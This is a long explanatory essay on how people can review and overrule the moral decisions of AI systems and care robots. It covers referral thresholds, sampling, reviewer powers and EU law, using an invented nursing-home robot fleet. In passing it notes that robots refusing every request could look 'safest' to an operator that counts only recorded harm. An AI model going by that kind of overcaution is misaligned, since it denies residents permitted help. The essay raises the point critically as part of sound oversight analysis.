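# Human review teams for the moral decisions of robots and AI systems

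## What it means for people to verify a machine's moral decisions

Human review of machine decisions means that people check what a robot or an AI system has decided, before or soon after the decision takes effect, and can change the result. It is one of several proposals for keeping machines morally acceptable. Others try to build the right conduct into the machine or keep it out of situations where it could do wrong. Human review assumes that the machine will sometimes decide badly and relies on people to correct it. European law already requires a version of this. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that judge who qualifies for essential public assistance as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them.

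Suppose a company has placed 20,000 care robots in nursing homes. Residents ask them for things like a blanket, a call to a daughter, another glass of wine, or help with the garden door. About 100 times a day, each robot chooses whether to comply with a request, refuse it, or report it to staff. Across the fleet, that is about two million decisions a day.

Most decisions a care robot makes are trivial. If a resident wants the curtains open and the robot opens them, nobody has grounds for complaint. A decision has moral content when it can wrong someone or trades one person's interests or rights against another's. Opening the curtains has moral content if a roommate is trying to sleep. Refusing to open the garden door may keep a confused resident off an icy path, or it may lock in a competent adult. Reporting can also have moral content, even though it looks like the cautious option, because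 a resident who asks the robot not to mention a fall loses some privacy if the robot mentions it.

With a human in the loop, the machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it, so the robot waits for a nurse to confirm its refusal. With a human on the loop, the robot refuses by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Usage varies, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines human in the loop more loosely, as real-time feedback that guides or corrects a system's outputs, and reserves human on the loop for low-risk systems. The stricter sense is more useful to inspectors, because they can see whether a decision waits for approval.

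Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. In one defence case, national law prevents that move regardless of what the technology can do, because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. A single system can also combine the two arrangements. Under the rule in *AllotNet*, the software may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". An equivalent rule in the nursing homes would let a robot comply on its own but require a nurse's approval to refuse.

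Under either arrangement, verification means checking one machine decision against the facts, the applicable rules and the values at stake, and having the power to change it. A reviewer is a person assigned to verify decisions. Someone who can see the robot's refusals but cannot reverse them is only an observer.

### Facts, rules and values

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, describe an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Move the scene to the nursing home and suppose that the robot refuses. What exactly does a reviewer check?

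Reviewers can verify the facts behind a decision and how a rule was applied. When a robot in a care home decides whether to serve a resident another glass of alcohol, a reviewer can use the robot's log and the medication chart to establish whether it was her second glass or her fourth, whether the robot recognised the right resident, and whether she takes a sedative that makes alcohol dangerous. If the home lets residents drink as they please unless a doctor has entered a restriction, the reviewer also looks for a restriction and checks whether it covers that evening. Rules leave room for interpretation, but a colleague with the same policy can check the reviewer's reading.

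Suppose that the facts are right and the policy does not cover the case. Whether the home should let a competent woman have a drink that will probably do her a little harm is then a value judgement. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do, since bringing the wine fulfils her request but also contributes to a poor health choice. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan think that the robot should usually bring it, depending on how drunk she is, because people do not normally override each other's choices for the sake of health.

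If a radiologist overrules software that has flagged a bleed in a head scan, a later scan or the patient's recovery will often show who was right. The hospital can then count the errors its radiologists caught and the ones they missed. The outcome of serving the resident wine doesn't show whether the decision was right. If she drinks it and sleeps well, a colleague can still hold that the home was careless, and if she falls, it may still have been right to serve her, because the risk was hers to take. More evidence will not end a disagreement over how much her freedom should weigh against her safety, because there is no agreed standard for checking that value judgement.

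The same problem arises in law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a company that sells software for choosing job interview candidates and sets its own fairness test, minimum selection rates for minority groups. They ask whether that test would bind the person who oversees the software at the employer. The seller, the employer, the legislature and the courts can have different standards of fairness, so an overseer told to catch unfair outputs must first know whose definition applies.

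In *What machines shouldn't do*, the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines at all. The abstract of a talk at Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research cluster, gives as a reason that for some of the decisions people now hand to machines, nobody can even in principle evaluate whether the machine works. Taken at full strength, this objection seems to apply to human reviewers too, because if nobody can tell whether a machine evaluates well, it is hard to see how anybody could tell whether a reviewer does.

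It also understates how much people agree on. Formosa and Ryan note that every plausible ethical theory condemns killing for fun, and that medicine has broadly shared principles. A robot that leaves a man on the floor because he was rude to it has decided wrongly by any reasonable standard. So some value judgements are clear, while others are disputed. In disputed cases, a reviewer needs a standard that someone with authority has written down, and the verdict can be no better than that standard. For instance, the standard might be that a competent resident's choice prevails unless serious harm is likely.

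When a reviewer overrides a machine, replacing its decision with another, the record should show whether the fault lay in the facts, the rule or the value judgement. Repeated overrides for factual errors point to bad sensors or outdated charts. Repeated overrides of value judgements may mean that the robots weigh considerations badly or that the reviewers disagree with the written standard.

### From supervisory control to society in the loop

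The phrase "human in the loop" predates the debate about machines' moral decisions. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces it to supervisory control, a branch of engineering that has for decades studied operators who set a machine's task, receive information from it and step in when something unusual happens, while a computer handles moment-to-moment control. Machine learning researchers then used the phrase for people who label images from which a system learns, or who mark emails as spam and so improve the filter. In a 2016 blog post, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described a more ambitious form in which experts in a field such as medicine or law help train the system, so that it learns their perspective along with the data.

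Feedback of this kind shapes how a system will behave in general, with no particular resident waiting for the result, whereas verification concerns one decision about one person, who suffers if the reviewer gets it wrong. A seller could truthfully advertise a "human in the loop" when the only humans involved labelled examples two years ago, so anyone assessing an existing arrangement should ask which kind of human involvement the seller means. Engineers may later use reviewers' overrides as feedback to train the robots, but a plan for feedback does not cover verification, or the reverse.

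Rahwan similarly distinguishes humans who improve a system's accuracy from humans who regulate its behaviour, and argues that even regulation by a human expert can fall short. A pilot who watches an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares, but many AI systems serve people whose interests conflict. Someone must then decide how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and which groups receive the benefits and which bear the burdens. An expert's skill does not settle either question. Rahwan calls the wider arrangement "society in the loop" and sums it up as human in the loop plus a social contract, in which the people affected negotiate the values and institutions check that the system complies.

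For the care robots, this means that residents, families and staff would help decide how much risk a competent resident may choose, and reviewers would apply the answer. Without such a standard, each nurse at a review desk sets the policy again in every case. Rahwan accepts that the two kinds of loop run at different speeds. Society in the loop is more like public comment on legislation than a ruling on a single case, so it can provide the standard that reviewers apply but cannot replace them.

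Rahwan argues well that a legitimate standard is needed but does not settle how to produce one. His best-developed example is an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, which had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, recounts the philosopher John Harris's objection that a preference does not become moral because millions share it. Rahwan also partly accepts an old complaint by the journalist Walter Lippmann, that the public cannot inform itself about every policy question, but insists that experts cannot dictate a society's values either. Different parties will also want different things from the standard. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, observe that designers, users and regulators each have their own motives for wanting a machine to behave ethically, and that each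 group needs assurance that it does.

### A working definition of oversight

By 2026 the field still lacked a common account of what human oversight involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers one that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Their work includes judging justice and fairness as well as detecting malfunctions.

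Oversight has to be "deliberate", so somebody must assign the role and train the person who fills it; a nurse who happens to be in the room is not enough. Under the definition, oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an organisation cannot show that its oversight works by pointing to the staff it has hired.

The framework distinguishes at least three layers of oversight. In the invented fleet they might look like this:

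| Layer | Who does it | What they look at | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A nurse at a review desk | One refusal, next to the resident's chart | That refusal |
| Systemic | The manufacturer's engineers | Patterns of refusals over weeks and across homes | The robots' software, or the way staff use them |
| Compliance | The operator's compliance officer | Complaints and logs, set against law and contracts | Whether the engineers must retrain the robots |

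Verification happens mainly in the real-time layer. The other layers exist because reviewers in that layer can't see some faults. If the robots refuse wine to women more often than to men, each refusal may look reasonable to the nurse who reads it, and only someone who sees the totals will notice the pattern. The layers therefore need ways to share what they find, so that a nurse who keeps seeing the same odd refusal can report it to the engineers.

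Gaube and colleagues also describe three degrees of success. In a handover, people take control when the machine fails or reaches its limits, as when the robot cannot understand a request and calls a nurse. Error detection is harder because the nurse must notice that a confident refusal was wrong. Synergy is the hardest, because it requires people and machine together to do better than either would alone. An organisation that sets up a review should say which of these it expects, because a team that manages handovers well may be poor at spotting errors.

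The definition is harder to apply to value judgements than to accidents. Its goals include protecting fundamental rights, but when a robot refuses someone a glass of wine without justification, the refusal causes no physical injury and does not appear in the incident log. An operator that counts only recorded harm could conclude that a robot is safest when it refuses every request.

### Three reasons for a human backstop

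The most common reason for having people review a machine's decisions is that machines make mistakes. Rahwan gives the example of a credit-scoring system that turns down an adult because someone mistyped the applicant's age, an error a person might spot from the photograph. People do catch such errors, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers often build these systems to overcome the failings of human experts, then appoint the same experts to oversee the systems. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. In 2016, Ito noted evidence from medicine and aviation that people wrongly overrule machines often enough to justify preventing them from doing so in some cases.

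A simple example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 refusals by the care robots are wrong, in ways that the facts or the rules can establish. The reviewers stop 70% of the wrong refusals (their hit rate) and mistakenly stop 2% of the right ones (their false alarm rate). They therefore correct 14 wrong refusals and overturn about 20 right ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the residents would be better off without the review. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, review reduces errors only when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*. As the robots improve, *p* shrinks, so the reviewers have to be more careful about what they stop.

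Human review can still be worthwhile because a nurse may have information that the robot lacks, for instance that the resident's husband died on this date last year. Where a wrong refusal does far more damage than a mistaken override, a fair number of false alarms is acceptable. But the benefit of review has to be demonstrated for each arrangement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, similarly treats human oversight as one more verification stage whose own reliability needs proof.

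A second reason is that someone must answer for the decision. Rahwan argues that a human in the loop assures the public that somebody will bear the consequences of a mistake, and so has an incentive to prevent it. This argument supports having an accountable person or company, but does not show that it must be the reviewer. Rahwan allows that the accountable person may sit in a much slower loop, as a vehicle's programmers do. Formosa and Ryan suggest that regulation can assign liability to manufacturers or owners, or require insurance, much as the law holds dog owners responsible for animals they do not fully control. They admit that insurance will not satisfy people who want to see an individual punished. Holding the reviewer responsible to satisfy them is risky, though. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means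 to prevent it, and of overseers who become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

The remaining reason applies even if the machine is always right. Susienka argues that in high-stakes cases a person has a claim to a decision-maker who understands what the decision means for that person's life. A patient who loses coverage for a life-saving treatment, or a defendant facing a life sentence, deserves someone who "bears the moral weight" of the choice. Susienka connects this to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as moral agents, and holds that an AI system cannot give it. At a meeting that Ito attended, several clergy and a philosopher said that it mattered more for judges to be human than to be correct.

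Under that position, some people may have to accept a worse decision so that a human makes it. Susienka acknowledges that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer the machine, and does not want to stop them. The argument covers only grave decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctors and patients. A decision about whether to give a resident a glass of wine would hardly qualify, but a decision to keep a resident from leaving the building might.

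Where the argument does apply, it requires more than review. Susienka doubts that giving a human the power to override the machine is enough, because psychological and organisational pressures lead that person to go along with it, and because the decision-maker remains distant from the people affected. A stranger working through a queue of refusals from 300 kilometres away bears little of the moral weight of each decision. On this view, the resident's own nurse should make the decision and tell her about it in person, and the robot should at most supply information.

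### Whether machines should make such decisions at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute an assumption behind review teams, that the machine may decide first. They object to artificial moral agents, robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety without real-time human input. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is surrounded by vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason ethically; its handlers train it to be safe. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves life-and-death decisions to the operator. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend designing robots to be safe and restricting the settings they work in, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They also reject the promise that machines will reason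 about morality better than people, because "better" presupposes a standard of moral truth that philosophers have not agreed on.

Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), machine ethicists who study how to build ethical behaviour into machines, answered in a joint paper. Formosa and Ryan then set out a point-by-point reply. They argue that safety is not enough when doing nothing lets harm happen, when one person's safety competes with another's, or when safety conflicts with a different value. A robot built only for safety would try to ensure that a patient always takes the prescribed medicine, ignoring the patient's right to refuse. In such cases, they want a machine that can weigh the considerations when passing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

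Much of the dispute is about when the moral decision takes place. A care robot with a fixed instruction to report every refused pill doesn't weigh anything, but its reports still override residents' wishes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the people who wrote the instruction made that decision and remain responsible for it, as they think it should be. Formosa and Ryan would answer that nobody can write instructions in advance for every situation in an ordinary, occupied building. They have the stronger argument for machines that move about among the public. Their main example, however, is a car that must brake or swerve in a fraction of a second, and few requests in a nursing home are that urgent. By their own condition, many of the care robots' harder decisions should go to a nurse, because one is nearby and a request for wine can wait five minutes.

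The two camps would still disagree about cases that cannot wait for review. For example, a resident with mild dementia might ask the robot to open the garden door at three in the morning, while the only nurse on duty is busy with an emergency upstairs. The robot affects her whether it opens the door, refuses, calls for help that will not come in time or does nothing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want the home to have prevented this situation with a lock, an alarm or a second nurse. If the home has not done so, the robot's choice takes effect before any reviewer sees it.

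## Choosing which decisions people must review

Nurses can review only a small fraction of the two million decisions that the hypothetical care robots make each day, and they cannot correct the ones they never see. The operator therefore has to choose which decisions the nurses review, and whether they do so before or after the robot acts.

Referral means sending a machine's decision to human reviewers. The machine's own uncertainty, a written rule, a random draw or a complaint can trigger a referral. An operator can combine the five methods below.

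| Method | What it catches | What it misses | How much delay it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Potentially any error, before it does harm | Errors that tired reviewers wave through | Every decision must be able to wait for a person |
| Referral when the machine is unsure | Cases that the machine finds hard | Confident mistakes | Only the referred decisions have to wait |
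| Referral by category of harm | Errors in the listed kinds of decision, even confident ones | Harms that nobody listed, and cases that the machine puts in the wrong category | Listed decisions have to wait, so urgent ones need another safeguard |
| Random sampling | Recurring errors of any kind, including unexpected ones | Most individual errors, and nearly all rare ones | Any delay, because the review can come afterwards |
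| Review on appeal | Errors that someone notices and disputes | Errors against people who do not know about them or cannot complain | Days or weeks, if the operator can still reverse the decision |

Having people approve every decision suits a system that makes a few serious decisions a day. In the fleet, this would have nurses spend nearly all their time approving decisions about blankets and curtains.

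Appeals take little work to handle, but an operator that relied on them would hear mostly about refusals, and mostly from residents who can speak up for themselves. A resident may complain when the robot refuses her a glass of wine, but she probably won't complain when it brings her a fourth glass. Residents with dementia may forget a refusal, and those without visitors have nobody to complain for them.

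### When a referral is worth its cost

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a design called "active moderation", in which people take over the cases that an AI system cannot handle reliably. Anyone building it has to decide how much doubt is enough to refer a case to a person.

A simple rule is to refer a decision for review when *p* × *H* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the decision is wrong, *H* is the harm it would do if wrong, and *c* is the burden of review. That burden includes the reviewer's time and whatever the resident suffers by waiting.

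Suppose a review costs €2 and wrongly refusing a resident a glass of wine does €20 of harm. The robot should then refer a refusal when the chance of error is above 10%. If the robot estimates that chance at 4%, the expected harm is 80 cents and the robot can act alone. Now suppose wrongly opening the garden door to a confused resident in winter does €50,000 of harm. The threshold falls to 0.004%, or one in 25,000. An operator would struggle to show that a robot's estimates of its own errors are that accurate, so the robot should send every such request to a nurse. The same reasoning applies to other types of decision where a mistake could do grave harm.

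The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. With the 70% hit rate and 2% false alarm rate from the earlier example, reviewing a wine refusal prevents an expected harm of 0.7 × *p* × €20 but causes 0.02 × (1 − *p*) × €20 through mistaken overrides. The difference exceeds €2 only when *p* is above about 17%, compared with the 10% threshold for perfect reviewers.

The euro values are a crude way to compare harms, and setting them involves value judgements. Residents and staff should help to set them, because an engineer who enters a low figure for a missed evening walk is also deciding that nurses will rarely review decisions that cause a resident to miss one.

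A threshold can also be too low. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners that flag visitors for a manual search. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the searchers may have been tired and may have lost trust in a scanner whose alarms were overwhelmingly false. Their explanation is conjecture about one incident, but it raises the possibility that each needless referral makes reviewers less attentive to the next, an effect the formula leaves out.

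### Cases that the machine does not recognise

The calculation works only if the machine has reasonable estimates of *p* and *H*. Suppose that a resident asks the robot to open the curtains while her roommate is asleep. The robot's software checks whether it heard the request correctly and whether it can reach the curtains without knocking anything over. It finds no problem with either, so it reports a 0.1% chance of error and treats the possible harm as trivial. These estimates are low because the software has not detected that the case has moral content, and so leaves out the roommate's interest in sleeping.

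Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because a threshold low enough to make the robot refer this request would make it refer almost every other request too. A list of categories also fails if it includes "requests that affect another resident" but relies on the robot to recognise those requests.

A machine that does not recognise a case can alert a person too late. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing away from a crosswalk. For 4.1 seconds it switched between classifying the pedestrian as "another vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The driver, who was looking down, received the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. This was an error of perception, but a system can also lack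 a moral category it needs to recognise a case.

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) separates making a decision from noticing that it has moral content, a task the paper calls moral supervision. It describes four patterns for dividing the work between people and machines, using surveillance drones and surgical robots as examples.

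In the "human moral decision maker" pattern, a person watches the machine work and takes over when a moral decision comes up. The machine needs no moral competence, only the ability to halt and resume at any time. But the person has to follow the task closely enough to step in, which becomes impossible as the number of drones grows. A person with too little to do may also get drowsy or distracted. When the person misses a moral decision, the machine makes it by default.

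In "supported moral decision-making", the person no longer has to follow the task but still watches for moral decisions. When the person interrupts the machine, it explains the situation. If a surgeon moves to fix a complication, the surgical robot might point out that the repair would leave the patient with a quality of life that the patient had earlier ruled out. The explanation can also bias the surgeon. Van der Waa and colleagues concede that watching only for moral decisions may be just as tiring as watching everything.

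In "coactive moral decision-making", the person does other work until the machine recognises a moral decision. The machine then hands over the case, explains it and helps the person decide. Waymo's driverless cars similarly call on remote staff when they need help. Of the patterns in which a person decides, only this one could work for 20,000 robots, because no nurse has to watch a robot that is fetching blankets. But the nurse cannot intervene in a case that the robot fails to raise, and the handover may take longer than the situation allows.

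In the last pattern, "autonomous moral decision-making", people state their values beforehand and engineers build them into the machine, which then both recognises and makes moral decisions. In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues judged this impossible with the technology of the time. They also doubted that anyone could elicit human values adequately, or know when to elicit them again as they change.

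A more capable machine will miss fewer moral decisions, but both patterns that don't require people to watch the machine still depend on it to detect those decisions. The operator therefore needs a way to find out how many it misses.

### What random sampling adds

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of review, however confident the machine is. Suppose the operator randomly draws 2,000 of the fleet's two million decisions each day, and the robots overlook a roommate's interests 1,000 times a day. The sample will contain one such case a day on average, and the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000, or about 63%. If reviewers recognise 70% of the cases they see, they have about a 50% chance of finding at least one on any given day and a better than 99% chance within a week.

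Once reviewers find a case that a robot should have referred to them, the operator can search the logs for similar cases and add a rule. For example, the rule could require robots to refer any request about light or noise in a shared room after nine in the evening. The robot can apply that rule using the clock and the room list, without recognising anyone's interests.

Sampling one in 1,000 decisions does little for the people whom the robots wrong in the meantime, since reviewers never see 999 out of 1,000 of those cases. It also misses most rare disasters. If the robots make a certain fatal mistake once a month, the sample will include it about once every 83 years. Grave harms therefore need a category rule even when they are rare.

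A clean sample doesn't prove much either. If reviewers find no faults in 2,000 decisions, the operator can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 0.15%, which still allows up to 3,000 faults a day across the fleet. Even that limit assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any fault in the decisions they checked.

Reviewers need information from outside the robot's log. If the log records only that the robot opened the curtains on request, a nurse will approve the decision for the same reason the robot made it. A nurse who also has the room list and the time of day can see that someone else was probably asleep. A reviewer should visit the home for some of the sampled decisions and ask the people who were there.

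### Moral decisions made in advance

When a decision has to be made faster than reviewers can respond, people can sometimes make it beforehand. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that people must make every moral decision, but that a machine may carry out one that people have "premade". For example, when a crew launches a guided torpedo, the crew makes the moral decision, and the torpedo only carries it out when it hits its target.

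Their other examples are less clear. An intelligent naval mine explodes when it detects a ship with a predefined acoustic signature, and an unmanned vessel might have orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. The less precisely people describe the target, the more the machine decides for itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues see this as a spectrum with no definable boundary, and leave experts to judge whether a machine is free to interpret its orders.

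Instructions to a nursing home robot also vary in how much they leave the robot to decide. A resident and her doctor might agree on two glasses of wine an evening, and a robot that counts the glasses only carries out their decision. If the robot is told to refuse wine "when it would be harmful", it has to decide what counts as harm. An operator can test an instruction by asking several nurses what the robot should do under it in a dozen sample cases. If the nurses disagree, the instruction leaves the moral decision to the robot.

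People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the circumstances than people who decide on the spot. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping live control for last-minute adjustments. Instructions can go out of date. For example, a new prescription for a sedative should suspend an earlier agreement about wine until someone has reviewed it.

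Deciding in advance is also the best available way to handle the case of the resident with mild dementia who wants to go into the garden at three in the morning. During the day, she, her family and the staff can settle what the robot should do if no nurse is free. They might decide that it should open the door and go with her in mild weather, but keep the door shut and offer her tea if there is frost. To follow that decision, the robot needs to know only the temperature outside and who is on duty.

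*AllotNet*, a design that Mark Nowak of Conflux Laboratory published in November 2026, lets software queue aid cases but not reject anyone. The software ranks households, predicts outcomes and fits the queue to the budget. A person judges the cases, sets the weights behind the ranking, and can veto the software's choices or ask for the reasons. This is referral by category, where the category is every decision that would deny someone aid.

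The paper gives a good reason for the rule. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households, and in a rural evaluation it missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. But a queue can exclude people without rejecting them. If the money covers 1,000 households and reviewers start at the top, the household in place 5,000 gets nothing, and no person reviews its case. A stricter rule would set a deadline for a person to decide each household's case and have reviewers sample from the bottom of the queue. Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how reviewers will treat the real queue.

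The rule also covers only wrongful refusals. In the nursing homes, a nurse would review every refusal, but nobody would review a robot's decision to open the garden door for a confused resident in freezing weather.

### What a reviewer can change

Referring a decision to a person achieves little if that person can do nothing useful with it. Chiodo and colleagues classify set-ups by how far a person's answer can change the result. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, a computation that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their scheme the person is the outside source, and a question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results. Stopping the machine doesn't count as a different result.

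Under trivial monitoring, the machine requests no real input from the person, who can only let it continue or stop it. Examples are a driver who can only accept or ignore the one route a navigation program offers, and a nurse whose only control over a robot is its off switch. People in this role tend to follow the machine, get tired or lack the courage to stop it. The set-up can also hide how little power they have. Chiodo and colleagues put the Uber test car in this group. Its driver was supposed to keep hands and feet hovering over the controls, and had nothing to do for the 19 minutes before the crash.

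In endpoint action, the machine does its work and then a person makes one real decision, which determines the final result. The driver picks from several routes, or the nurse decides whether the resident gets the wine. The result depends on that one decision, so the set-up fails when the information is incomplete, the request comes late or the person makes a mistake, with no second reviewer to catch it.

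Chiodo and colleagues use the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, which involved a conventional alarm system rather than AI, to show several of these failures together. The alarm sent the message "fire" without an exact location to an employee on his third day in the job. The guard he sent to check climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. A robot that pages a nurse with the words "door request" would risk similar confusion. The page should include the resident's name, which door it is, the weather and any restriction on the resident's chart.

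In involved interaction, the machine asks several real questions, with no limit set in advance, and each answer affects what it does next. If the driver says they want to visit a sibling, the navigation program might ask about dates and luggage, then suggest the train. At the garden door, the robot could ask the nurse whether the resident has been out alone before and whether anyone can join her, then propose a short walk with a care assistant. Long exchanges can tire people and let their biases build up. Such exchanges can also look thorough while changing very little, and it is hard to tell afterwards whose input caused a mistake.

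Chiodo and colleagues recommend at least endpoint action where the stakes are high, and ideally involved interaction, which gives people more chances to notice problems and bring in their own values. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test whether people in such set-ups catch more errors. For the care robots, long exchanges make sense for a few grave decisions, such as keeping a resident indoors, but one well-prepared question is enough for a decision about a glass of wine.

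### What the law sends to a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions when the decision is needed for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract exception may automate the decision, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome, as GRC World Forums explains.

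In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even when a bank employee formally refuses the loan. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the employee, who considered only the score, had become a trivial monitor. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, human intervention must involve real deliberation. An operator therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone confirm whatever the machine recommends.

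A later ruling makes appeals more useful by helping people tell whether they have grounds to object. According to a review of 2025 judgments on Mondaq, the court held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025) that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied well enough for people to understand which of their data it used and how.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree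 on a new text.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article mostly lets companies choose which outputs people check.

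The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these reviewers may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. False matches in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum could be among the most damaging, but the requirement does not apply in these areas where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

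These Article 14 duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

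Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly. Lawmakers instead set requirements through the sector's own rules.

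Article 14 may therefore never apply directly to the invented fleet. A robot that answers residents' requests does not clearly fall under Annex III unless it also does something like infer their emotions, and it may count as machinery. Article 22 could cover a decision to keep a resident indoors, but is unlikely to cover one about a glass of wine. No legal rule will identify most of the decisions that nurses review, so the operator will have to choose them.

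## Choosing the reviewers

Once the operator knows which decisions people will review, it has to choose the reviewers. Suppose a robot in the invented fleet refuses to walk a resident to the chapel because her chart lists her as likely to fall. A nurse at the home may know that she makes the trip every Sunday with her walking frame. An engineer may know that this model of robot mistakes walking frames for obstacles. An ethicist might ask why a risk she accepts should be a reason to refuse at all. The resident can explain what missing the service means to her.

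A review team may need four kinds of knowledge: of the setting (here nursing, elsewhere law or aid work), of the system and its typical faults, of ethics, and of what the decision is like for the people it affects. Few reviewers have all four, but the three layers of oversight need them in different proportions.

| Knowledge | Real-time layer | Systemic layer | Compliance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
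| The setting | Needed for every case | Helps to explain patterns, such as a rise in refusals during a flu outbreak | Needed to judge whether staff could have followed a rule |
| The system and its faults | A short, current list of known faults | Needed in depth | Enough to question the engineers' account |
| Ethics | Enough to notice moral content and apply the written standard | Helps to decide which differences between groups are unfair | Needed in depth, to find gaps in the standard |
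| What the decision is like for those affected | The reviewer asks the resident if there is time | Interviews with residents, including those who never complain | Residents and families help to revise the standard |

For the real-time layer, the operator should start with people who know the setting, because it is easier to teach a nurse a dozen typical faults than to teach an engineer nursing. Much of a nurse's knowledge is also tacit, which means that nurses learn it by doing the work and could not write it all down. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley apply the idea of tacit knowledge to a long dispute over whether moral philosophers on ethics committees count as moral experts.

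### Whether ethicists judge better

Peter Singer argues in *Writings on an Ethical Life* that someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who has neither. Lohmar (2021) builds on this argument in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*. Before an important decision, such as whether to become vegetarian, people collect facts, look for biases and talk to others because they expect their later judgement to be more accurate than their first reaction. Moral philosophers prepare in the same way for moral questions in general, and they also have training in logic, concepts and theories, and colleagues who attack their mistakes. Lohmar concludes that they are more reliable than the average person, though perhaps less reliable in their field than doctors or engineers are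 in theirs.

David Archard, another philosopher, replies that even a sophisticated moral theory ultimately rests on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already understand. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects that argument. Experts also disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists differ over cases, principles and ethical frameworks. An operator that hires one ethicist therefore gets one of several expert views.

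In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. This suggests that philosophical training does not make such judgements more stable, even against a factor that almost nobody would defend as a moral reason.

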